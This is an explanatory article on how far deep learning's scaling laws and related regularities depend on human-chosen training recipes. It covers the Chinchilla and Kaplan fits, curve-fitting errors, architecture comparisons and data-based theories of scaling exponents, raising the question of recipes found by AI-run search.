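# How Far Deep Learning's Empirical Laws Depend on Human-Chosen Training Recipes

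## Training recipes and the regularities measured on them

A training recipe is the full set of choices that produces a machine-learning model: its architecture, the mixture of data it learns from, the loss it minimizes, the optimizer and its schedule, the regularization, and any later training stages. Deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind current language models, has little theory for predicting a model's properties from its recipe, so researchers train and measure many models and look for recurring patterns, called empirical laws. The best known are scaling laws, fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data or computing budget grows. Other regularities concern how models change during training, and which solution a network reaches when many would fit its data. People chose nearly all the recipes behind these findings, from a fairly narrow range.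 AI systems have now begun to design recipes too, which raises the question of which laws would still hold for unfamiliar recipes.

### What a recipe contains

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a current recipe in some detail. Like any language model, DeepSeek's model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The architecture fixes how the parameters combine. DeepSeek's model is a transformer, the design that most language models share, with 40 layers that pass information between positions in the text. It is also a "mixture of experts", which means each layer has 384 alternative blocks of parameters and sends each token through only six of them, plus one block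 that every token uses. The main network has 552 billion parameters, but only about 16 billion are active for each token the model generates.

Training starts from random parameters and repeats one step many times. In each step, the model predicts every next token in a batch of text, the loss measures the error in its predictions, and the optimizer changes the parameters to reduce the loss. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. The average loss per token on text held out of training is called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

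Optimizers differ in how they turn the same information into a step. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch fastest. Adam rescales the step separately for each parameter. Muon computes the step for a whole weight matrix at once and equalizes its size across the matrix's singular directions, so that a few strong directions do not dominate. DeepSeek used Muon for most weight matrices and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for some smaller components. The learning rate sets the step size. DeepSeek raised it over the first 2,000 steps, held it constant until the model had processed 28 trillion tokens, cut it tenfold by 40 trillion, and kept it there until training ended at 45 trillion. DeepSeek set weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, to 0.1.

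The data for pretraining, the main stage, contained seven text-only tokens for each multimodal one, and DeepSeek filtered out machine-written text that added little information. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on example answers. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens what succeeded, and finally distillation, in which a model learns to match the outputs of other models. A common approximation for compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is six operations per parameter per token. For 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, that is roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

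A run of that size is too large to tune by trial and error, so DeepSeek used a "scaling ladder", a series of smaller runs of increasing size, to guide its choices for the large ones. This method is useful only if the results of the smaller runs predict those of the larger ones.

### The standard scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, supplied the formula that most such predictions use. They trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss as

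L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have because text is partly random. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample. These two terms are the reducible loss, the part that more scale can remove. A and B are called coefficients, and α and β are called exponents. Only E is defined without reference to the learner, and even E changes with the data mixture. Hoffmann and colleagues defined the size term as how far a perfectly trained transformer falls short of the ideal predictor, so A and α depend on the architecture by definition.

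Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting routine had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann and colleagues had tested their law by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected values, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. A model with that loss is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The floor, E, makes up more than nine-tenths of this loss, so small percentage differences in total loss can reflect large differences in compute.

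When a developer splits a compute budget optimally between N and D, both penalty terms fall with compute at the same rate, with exponent αβ/(α+β). The exponent is about 0.15 in the original fit and about 0.18 in the corrected one. This sizeable difference came from better curve-fitting, with no change in the training recipe.

### Exponents, coefficients and compute multipliers

Suppose reducible loss falls as compute^−0.15, so each doubling of compute cuts that loss by about a tenth. If a new recipe lowers the coefficient but leaves the exponent unchanged, the curve on a log-log plot moves down and keeps its slope. The usual measure of such a gain is the compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the old recipe needs to match the new one. Because the exponent is unchanged, a multiplier of 1.4 in a small test would also be 1.4 in the largest run.

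Now suppose that the new recipe raises the exponent by 10%, from 0.15 to 0.165, and that the two recipes perform equally at some starting scale. When compute has grown by a factor of G, matching the new recipe's performance with the old one takes G^1.1 times the starting compute, so the multiplier is G^0.1. That is about 1.6x after 100-fold growth, 2.5x after 10,000-fold growth and 4x after million-fold growth. Such an improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that its multiplier changes with the amount of compute. At the starting scale the multiplier is 1, so a researcher who tested only there would see no gain and discard the idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) warns that innovations which matter greatly at large scale may look modest in small experiments.

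Developers often report an efficiency gain as a single figure. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), about a large open-weight model, credits changes in architecture, training and data with a roughly 2.5x improvement in "overall scaling efficiency" over its predecessor. Readers cannot tell from this figure whether the gain would be the same with a hundred times more compute. Field-wide estimates of progress have the same ambiguity. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that better algorithms shift the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute, though the paper acknowledges that they might change its slope.

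### Inductive bias

Two recipes could reach the same loss and still yield models that behave differently in new situations, which no scaling law for loss would reveal. A network with billions of parameters could fit its training data in a vast number of ways, and these solutions give different outputs on inputs that the data did not cover. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, a rule that detects cows and a rule that detects grass score equally well on those photographs but differ on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Inductive bias is what makes a learner prefer one of many functions that fit the training data equally well. Some of it comes from the architecture, and some from explicit penalties. The part that comes from the optimizer is called implicit bias.

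### Why the laws might not carry over

Researchers measured the regularities on a small region of the possible recipes, and AI-run search may find recipes outside it. The worry is that forecasts of capability and expectations about behavior, which rest on the regularities, may fail for models trained with those recipes.

There is good evidence that the region is small, at least in its finer settings. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a "standard pre-training recipe" consisting of a Llama-style transformer (after Meta's widely copied models), AdamW with momentum settings of 0.9 and 0.95, a default weight decay of 0.1, and a cosine learning-rate schedule. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026), which is about a different question, uses the same optimizer, the same three numbers and a cosine schedule. The *Index SLM Technical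 Report* (2026) holds the learning rate constant before a final decay instead of using a cosine, but its other settings are the same. Even DeepSeek, which switched to Muon for most of its weights, rescaled Muon's steps so that it could reuse the AdamW learning rate. Still, DeepSeek's architecture, optimizer and data are very different from those of 2022, so the region has moved, and developers kept using scaling ladders as it moved.

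Recipe search is an automated loop, now often run by language-model agents, that proposes, tests and keeps changes to a recipe. It can drop a setting even if everyone else uses it. In August 2026 Anthropic described agents that search the literature, propose a training method to correct an alignment failure, try it in runs of about 30 minutes on one chip, and improve it over many rounds. Whether such loops produce recipes far from human practice is an empirical question, but a change whose effect depends on scale is hardest to recognize in short runs.

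Forecasters, regulators and people who use alignment techniques all rely on these regularities continuing to hold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* says that many capability forecasts assume training efficiency improves smoothly regardless of the level of compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that scaling laws let regulators predict roughly what a given training run will produce, as long as scale remains the main driver. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and so only indirectly shape a model's internal structure and how it generalizes. Anyone who uses such a technique is therefore relying on training data to affect generalization as it has before.

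A failed prediction about training matters more than one about how most other engineered products are made, because trained weights are very hard to inspect. Nobody can tell from 552 billion numbers what the model will do in a situation that no tester thought of. Repeating the run is hardly an option either, since estimates in Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* range from hundreds of millions to a billion dollars per run. Developers therefore rely on regularities of the training process, which can work remarkably well within a single recipe. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model page from an open research project, reports a forecast that the project registered in advance. Using 300 times less compute than the target run, the forecasters predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%. On the corrected Chinchilla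 fit, an error of that size at Chinchilla's scale would correspond to about 15% in compute.

### The main reply

The regularities may depend little on the details of the recipe and come instead from the data, or from mechanisms that any workable recipe shares. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes one way the data could produce them, in which the variation in the data already follows a power law and this makes the test loss follow one too. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) instead proposes that generic features of training fix the exponents, and that changes in architecture or data details alter only the coefficients. If so, a recipe that an AI system invents would start from a different level of loss but improve with scale at the same rate as human-chosen recipes.

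The breadth of the older evidence favors some version of this reply. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, note that power laws turn up across nearly all model types and in vision, language and audio, though the exponents range from about 0.07 to 0.35 depending on the task. But *Neural Scaling Universality* presents its thesis as a hypothesis awaiting full verification. It expresses the hope that studying the present class of laws will help people find a better class or a way out of it altogether, and a capable search might find that way out first. The reply also concerns only loss. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin treat the claim that loss falls predictably as separate from the claim that new abilities appear, and a fixed exponent would not by itself determine a model's inductive bias.

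### Three ways a regularity can fail

The mildest failure is a shift in the formula's fitted numbers. An earlier OpenAI study by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally. They traced the disagreement partly to the Kaplan group's use of one learning-rate schedule for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Refitting the formula on the new recipe corrects the numbers, but this requires new runs, and the shift can be hard to notice. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published scaling ladders and searched for alternative curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest measured compute, these curves differed by factors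 of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. Two recipes may therefore appear to have different exponents when the data are insufficient to establish a difference.

A regularity can also change its form, so that the old formula no longer fits with any constants. The standard law adds a term for model size to a term for data, which implies that more data helps a small model as much as a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that size and data interact. They captured this by raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k, where k = 1 gives the standard law. On their own runs, this reduced the average error of the most distant predictions from 5.2% to 0.7%. The standard law had fitted well in the middle of the range, but poorly where models were large or small for their data. At the largest budgets, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed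 by a factor of 100 between the two formulas. A more basic problem is that a new architecture can make it unclear what to count as N, the number of parameters. DeepSeek's model, for example, has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a lookup memory. Of those in the main network, 16 billion are active when it writes and 8 billion when it reads a prompt.

Finally, a regularity can disappear. Loss might stop falling as compute grows, a "flattening" that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say would refute the scaling law for loss. A pattern that existed only because of weight decay would vanish under a recipe without it, and a preference for certain solutions that came from how Adam takes steps could vanish under another optimizer. Refitting does not help in these cases. A change in model behavior may not even show up as a departure from a fitted curve, because two recipes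 can match in loss at every scale while their models generalize differently.

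## How tuning and architecture change measured scaling laws

To measure a scaling law, researchers must decide which models to train, how to tune them, what to count as a parameter, and which curve to fit. Some of these decisions are part of the training recipe and others only part of the measurement, but both kinds can change the exponent. If two published exponents differ, that is therefore only weak evidence that the recipes differ until someone has checked how each team got its exponent.

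### Fitting a scaling law

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used a common procedure to estimate the best model size for each compute budget. They trained transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and measured the loss whenever a run's compute reached one of 12 preset budgets, each twice the one before. At a given budget, a small model has seen many tokens and a large model few, so the loss is lowest at some size in between. On log-log axes, these best sizes lie close to a straight line whose slope is the exponent a in N* ∝ C^a, where C is compute and N* is the best number of parameters. Extending the line gives a recommended model size for untried budgets.

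Other studies fit the whole formula, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to all the runs at once. A numerical routine adjusts the five constants to bring predicted losses as close as possible to measured ones, usually from many starting points because it can get stuck on a poor answer. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so the best model size for a given C can be found by substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and minimizing the loss over N. The best N grows as C^a, where a = β/(α+β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and model and data should grow at the same rate. This allocation exponent is distinct from αβ/(α+β), which sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows.

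Scaling laws also depend on which runs are used to fit them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests how well laws fitted to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters predict loss at other ratios. Hoffmann's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and the older formula of Kaplan and colleagues explained 50%.

Every model in the family also needs a learning rate, a batch size (the amount of text per training step) and other settings, and the best values change with model size. Tuning each size separately takes a lot of computation. Porian and colleagues used about 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations to search for good settings, more than the 1.5 × 10²⁰ of a basic scaling experiment. Many researchers avoid this extra work by using the same settings at every size, which contributed to the best-known disagreement in the field.

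### The Kaplan and Chinchilla discrepancy

Kaplan's advice to put most extra compute into model size corresponds to an allocation exponent of 0.73, and Hoffmann's advice to grow model and data equally corresponds to 0.5. The figure of 0.73 already included a correction for batch size, and the raw one was 0.88. Porian and colleagues approximately reproduced the raw result and then changed one thing at a time until they reached Hoffmann's. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of filtered web pages:

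| Cumulative change | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten warmup for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune optimizer settings by size, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first correction changes only how compute is counted. Kaplan's group had left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. This omission understated the total by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

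The second concerns warmup, the opening phase of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's group fixed it at about 1.6 billion tokens for all models. At small budgets, the best amount of data was close to or below this figure, so small models had to train on extra tokens to finish warmup. This inflated the data requirement at those budgets, which made the best model size seem to climb steeply as budgets grew.

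Correcting the later decay of the learning rate moved the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann's group had partly blamed that decay for the gap. Their result can be reproduced without any decay, as the last row of the table shows. Batch size accounted for more of the remaining gap. With about 524,000 tokens in every batch, the small runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Smaller batches helped, as long as AdamW also averaged its gradient statistics over more steps.

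In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the difference between the two laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's group had excluded the embedding parameters, which store a vector for each token in the vocabulary. These make up about half of a model with 20 million parameters and a negligible share of a very large one. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, and left out the embeddings. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula implies about 0.5. They also trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

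The two explanations agree on the direction of the counting error but not on how much of the discrepancy it explains. Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted figure of 0.73 and did not identify the warmup problem, which changed the exponent by 0.10 in the larger study by Porian's group. That study used about a thousand times more compute, so its breakdown is better supported. Tuning mattered even in Pearce and Song's tiny experiments, where using one learning rate for all model sizes instead of the best for each raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58.

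Pearce and Song also examined how loss falls with compute. Kaplan's group had reported an exponent of 0.057, while Hoffmann's data gave 0.155 to 0.178, roughly three times as much. Much of this gap arises because Kaplan's formula lacked the floor, E. When they fitted a curve without a floor to simulated Chinchilla data, again using small models and leaving out embedding parameters, Pearce and Song got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

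### When an error changes the slope

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately corrupted the parameter counts in Hoffmann's data and refitted the law. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the coefficient A but left the exponent α almost unchanged. Adding the same number to every count did change α, which rose from 0.199 to 0.481 as the added number went from about minus 40 million to plus 40 million. A fixed addition increases a small model's count by a much larger percentage than a big model's, which narrows the relative range of sizes and makes the loss appear to fall faster with each doubling.

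A recipe flaw that wastes the same proportion of every model's compute shifts the scaling curve, while one that hurts small models most makes it steeper. Porian's group found that poor warmup and optimizer settings hurt small models most. Correcting each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 per token at the smallest budgets and by very little at the largest. A recipe with badly tuned small runs can therefore appear to scale better than it does. A recipe tuned carefully on small models and used unchanged on large ones can appear to scale worse than it does.

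By contrast, the benefit of learning-rate decay grew with compute. Decay appeared to make the loss fall faster but barely changed the allocation exponent, so a recipe choice can matter for one scaling law but not another.

Porian and colleagues also found that a power law with a floor extrapolated the loss well only when the settings were tuned. When they trained a 901-million-parameter model with more compute than those runs had used, its loss matched the predicted trend. They suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of well-chosen settings. If so, some of the smoothness that forecasters rely on comes from engineers' tuning.

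### Errors in the curve-fitting

Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data and raised the data exponent, β, from the published 0.28 to about 0.37. At Chinchilla's budget, the original constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, while the refitted ones imply about 20. Hoffmann's group had used that lower ratio for Chinchilla, based on their other two methods. The original fitting routine stopped early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up. Rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

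The original paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a. Besiroglu's group calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own fit to 240 runs has standard errors of about 0.02 on both α and β. Most studies use fewer runs, so they cannot reliably detect a difference of a few hundredths between two recipes.

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed the wider literature on scaling laws. Its summary table covers 51 papers, though one sentence in the text gives the total as 42. Only 19 papers shared their analysis code, and 28 described how they fitted the curve. Most of the papers that reported their number of data points had fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model above 2 billion parameters.

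They also fit their own scaling laws to three sets of runs, varying one decision at a time. Using a single learning rate for all model sizes, instead of tuning it, changed the law dramatically. Dropping the models above about 100 million parameters greatly shifted the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. Even the starting points for the fitting routine affected the fitted law in some datasets.

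Hoffmann and colleagues' advice in the Chinchilla paper to train on about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the constants they fitted. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper's model sizes could be interpreted in three ways, differing by up to 15%, and that all three gave a best ratio of about 20.

### Ten architectures on one recipe

Changing the architecture is a larger change than adjusting a warmup setting, and a team cannot predict its effect from a description of the design. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) points out that testing architectures is the only precise way to compare them.

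In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested ten architectures, training more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. For the standard transformer, the loss fell by about 0.54 for each tenfold increase in compute, the steepest slope of the ten. It fell by 0.25 for the Performer, which replaces attention (the transformer's comparison of every position in the text with the others) with an approximation that needs less compute. It fell by 0.08 for ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer.

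The ranking also changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, found by an earlier automated architecture search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47). At the largest size, its loss was clearly higher (1.55 against 1.49), even though it used more compute.

These slopes measure the drop in total loss as the models grow, with the number of training steps held fixed, so they are not exponents in the sense of Hoffmann's formula. A design that starts from a lower loss therefore has less room to improve. All the architectures also used nearly the same training recipe, taken from T5, a Google transformer project, so a low slope could mean either that an architecture scales badly or that the recipe did not suit it.

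The Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, shows how much the way a model is scaled up can affect its measured slope. Its published slope is 0.23, among the worst. But according to a footnote, Tay's group scaled the largest Switch model in a "pretty sub-optimal way", and its loss was higher than the next-largest model's. A line through the four smaller Switch models in the main results has a slope of about 0.50, close to the standard transformer's. Developers who trusted the published slope would have abandoned a design that DeepSeek and others now use in very large models.

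### Recurrent, hybrid and mixture-of-experts models

Later comparisons of the transformer with serious competitors have found much smaller differences in slope. For *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs. The xLSTM is a recurrent model, which reads text in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size. It had lower loss than the transformer at equal compute, across almost five orders of magnitude of compute. The exponents, fitted without a floor, were nearly equal, at 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer and 0.046 to 0.047 for the xLSTM, depending on the ratio of tokens to parameters. The transformer's exponent was slightly higher at every ratio they could compare. If that difference is real, the xLSTM's lead would slowly shrink with scale.

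This time, Beck's group adapted the shared recipe from an earlier xLSTM, a recurrent model. Their transformers gave an allocation exponent of 0.575, almost the same as Porian's group found before the final round of tuning. Beck's group acknowledge that tuning the settings for every model size would have taken considerably more compute. Some of the xLSTM's advantage may therefore come from settings that fit it better.

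*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for each attention layer, using the same data, optimizer settings and evaluation for all three. The team trained seven sizes of each, up to about 1 billion parameters, and took measurements at five amounts of data. When they fitted all five constants of the scaling law, α, the exponent for parameter count, was 0.252 for the transformer, 0.226 for the hybrid and 0.183 for the recurrent model. They call these exponents statistically indistinguishable, but the uncertainty is wide enough to hide important differences. If the point estimates were exact, a tenfold increase in parameters would reduce the loss due to limited model size by 44% for the transformer but only 34% for the recurrent model.

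To get a clearer comparison, Merrill and colleagues set both exponents to 0.22 for all three architectures and refitted the rest. The data coefficient, B, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is so small, this difference means the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same data penalty. This is good evidence that the hybrid learns more from each token, but it cannot show that the exponents are equal, because the method assumes they are.

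The fits held up reasonably well at larger scale. They predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter transformer and hybrid to within 0.3%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter transformer to within 1.7%. But the larger error is about 0.03 in loss, roughly the gap between the hybrid and the transformer at 7 billion parameters, so a forecast with an error that size can be too coarse to choose between two architectures.

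For mixture-of-experts models, the scaling exponent can depend on the number of experts. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a law that Clark and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which the logarithm of the loss is a log N + b log M + c log N log M + d, where M is the number of experts. The exponent on N is therefore a + c log M. Scaling differs more for more extreme designs, such as plain multilayer networks with no attention. Porian and colleagues cite a study in which the best size for these networks grew only as compute^0.35.

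A scaling law fitted on one tuned recipe describes that recipe together with its way of adjusting the settings as models grow. The law's exponents, but not its coefficients, are a reasonable first guess for a competitive new architecture tuned at every size. The exponents are a poor guess for an architecture that restricts how information moves through the text. A recipe invented by an AI system would need its own tuned runs at several sizes before anyone could tell whether the exponents carried over.

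### Loss-to-loss scaling

Developers care about more than the loss on one body of text, and here architecture seems to matter much less. A loss-to-loss curve plots a model's loss on one dataset against the same model's loss on another, leaving compute out. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that such curves follow a shifted power law,

L₂ ≈ K(L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

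where L₁ and L₂ are the two losses, E₁ and E₂ are their floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. For test questions, they measured the model's loss on the correct answer.

The study used more than 6,000 checkpoints (models saved during training) and compared models that differed in one respect. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, moved it moderately. Replacing a Llama or GPT transformer with Mamba, which has a recurrent design, made almost no difference, and the same was true of changing the model size or the length of text the model reads at once.

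This is compatible with the finding that architectures scale differently. Forecasting a test result from compute means first predicting pretraining loss from compute, then predicting test loss from pretraining loss. Architecture affects the first step because it determines how much compute a model needs to reach a given pretraining loss. The data mostly determine the second. Two architectures trained on the same data can therefore follow the same loss-to-loss curve but need different amounts of compute to reach the same point on it, and the one that needs less can change as compute grows.

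One result from Tay's group does not fit this account. Their largest MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between positions in a fixed pattern, reached a pretraining loss of 1.61, matching the second-largest standard transformer. After further training on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the Mixer scored 58.9 and the transformer 78.3. Tay's group suggests that these tasks require comparisons between separate pieces of text, which designs like the Mixer handle badly. Mayilvahanan's group compared only established, competitive language models and did not train them further on the test tasks, so their finding may not extend to less conventional designs.

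Mayilvahanan and colleagues also have limited evidence on optimizers, despite their many checkpoints. They varied the learning rate, schedule and weight decay, but excluded plain Adam because most of its runs failed to converge, which left AdamW as the only optimizer in that test. They limit their claim to conventional training and name a possible exception from earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues, in which starting with a shallow network and adding layers during training markedly changed how pretraining loss translated into task accuracy.

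## What sets the scaling exponent: data statistics or fixed mechanisms

The transformer and the xLSTM have nearly equal exponents, but agreement between existing architectures is only weak evidence about recipes that nobody has tried. Predicting the exponent for a new recipe requires an explanation of why loss follows a power law. Data-driven explanations attribute the power law to the training text, in which some patterns are common and many are rare. Fixed-mechanism explanations attribute it to features that almost all language models share, such as the function that turns scores into probabilities, so the exponent should be the same for nearly any text. Both kinds of explanation imply that most recipe changes don't affect the exponent, but they allow different exceptions.

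### The dimension of the data

An early argument that data statistics set the scaling exponent is geometric. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but photographs of a face differ in far fewer ways, such as lighting and angle. Researchers call the lower-dimensional surface on which real data lie the data manifold, and the number of independent directions on it the intrinsic dimension, d. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives an exponent from d alone.

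They assume that a network divides the manifold into small cells and spends a fixed number of parameters on each. It takes about s^−d cells of side s to cover the manifold, so N is proportional to s^−d. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and a flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s². The loss depends on the square of this error, or s⁴. Substituting s = N^(−1/d) gives

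L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the side of every cell takes 2^d times as many parameters, so loss falls slowly when d is large.

The 4/d formula worked well in experiments where small networks learned to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs. It worked less well for language. Kaplan's size exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 inside a GPT model. This doesn't contradict their theory, because they treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, since data with special structure are easier to learn. But the limit is very loose. It is 0.044 for d = 90, while the corrected Chinchilla exponent is 0.348.

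On this account, architecture affects the exponent only by changing d. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that a given dataset and task have a manifold of roughly fixed dimension, which would explain why different architectures scale alike. An architecture that represented the same data in fewer dimensions would scale better. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) proposes the exponent and the intrinsic dimension as targets for automated architecture search.

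### Common and rare skills

Other data-driven theories treat a body of text as a large collection of separate things to learn. In Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), each example contains one feature, and the learner answers correctly if it has seen that feature before. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to "quanta", skills or facts that a network either has or lacks.

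Suppose that the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^−a, where a is now the tail index and not the allocation exponent. In D examples, the learner meets pattern k about D × k^−a times. It therefore knows the patterns for which this number is above about one, which are those up to rank D^(1/a). The remaining loss is the combined frequency of all the rarer patterns. Beyond any rank K, these frequencies add up to an amount proportional to K^−(a−1), and setting K = D^(1/a) gives

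reducible loss ∝ D^(−(a−1)/a)

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Effective Frontiers* that the exponent stays the same if the learner needs to encounter a pattern several times instead of once. They also tested the formula on an artificial task with 1,000 tokens, in which a small network had to output the token it received. For tail indices of 1.3, 1.5 and 2.1, the formula predicts exponents of 0.231, 0.333 and 0.524, and the measured values were 0.240, 0.340 and 0.550. The match is good, but the task was built from independent patterns, so the result is not evidence that language consists of independent patterns.

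Michaud and colleagues ran a similar test with 500 small logic problems that appeared with unequal frequency. The network learned each problem rather suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly because the jumps came at different times. So a smooth scaling law can coexist with abrupt gains in particular abilities.

In real text, the patterns are hard to identify. Treating words as the patterns fails because word frequencies have a tail index close to 1, for which the formula gives a scaling exponent close to zero, as *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out. Michaud and colleagues instead grouped a language model's predictions into skills automatically, and tentatively found skill frequencies that roughly matched the model's scaling exponent.

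If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the theory also predicts a size exponent of a − 1, which determines the data exponent. The corrected Chinchilla size exponent of 0.348 would imply a data exponent of 0.26, well below the fitted 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes a similar pattern in published results, where the quanta model predicts the size exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

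Even in this theory, the recipe affects some of the exponents. Zou and colleagues' size exponent includes a factor for how efficiently an architecture turns parameters into stored patterns. Their exponent for training steps is (a−1)/a divided by a number, about 2 in their experiments, that measures how strongly training favors common patterns. Only the data exponent depends solely on the data, and they suggest developers could change that too by pruning the data.

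### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, avoid having to list skills by using two measurable properties of text. First, a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token, which falls toward its final value as n^−γ, where n is the number of preceding tokens. Second, the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^−β. This β is a property of the text, unrelated to the data exponent in Hoffmann's formula.

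In a training set of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of a size proportional to P^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the true correlation, n^−β, exceeds this noise. The usable context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to exploit everything within that distance, the remaining loss is what more distant tokens would have contributed, so

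reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The authors tested this on two datasets:

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and Llama-style ones on TinyStories. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their uncertainty over nearly the whole range of usable data. The theory also predicts how much data a model needs before it benefits from each length of context. When they used this prediction to rescale the loss curves for different context lengths, the curves fell on top of one another.

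Nothing in the formula was adjusted to fit the learning curves, which makes this the most demanding test that any of the data-driven theories has passed. But γ was estimated from the losses of trained models, because counting long sequences directly is infeasible. Transformers, Mamba and a model that looks up matching sequences gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. A bigger limitation is scale, since the usable context at the largest dataset size was only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens with contexts above 100,000.

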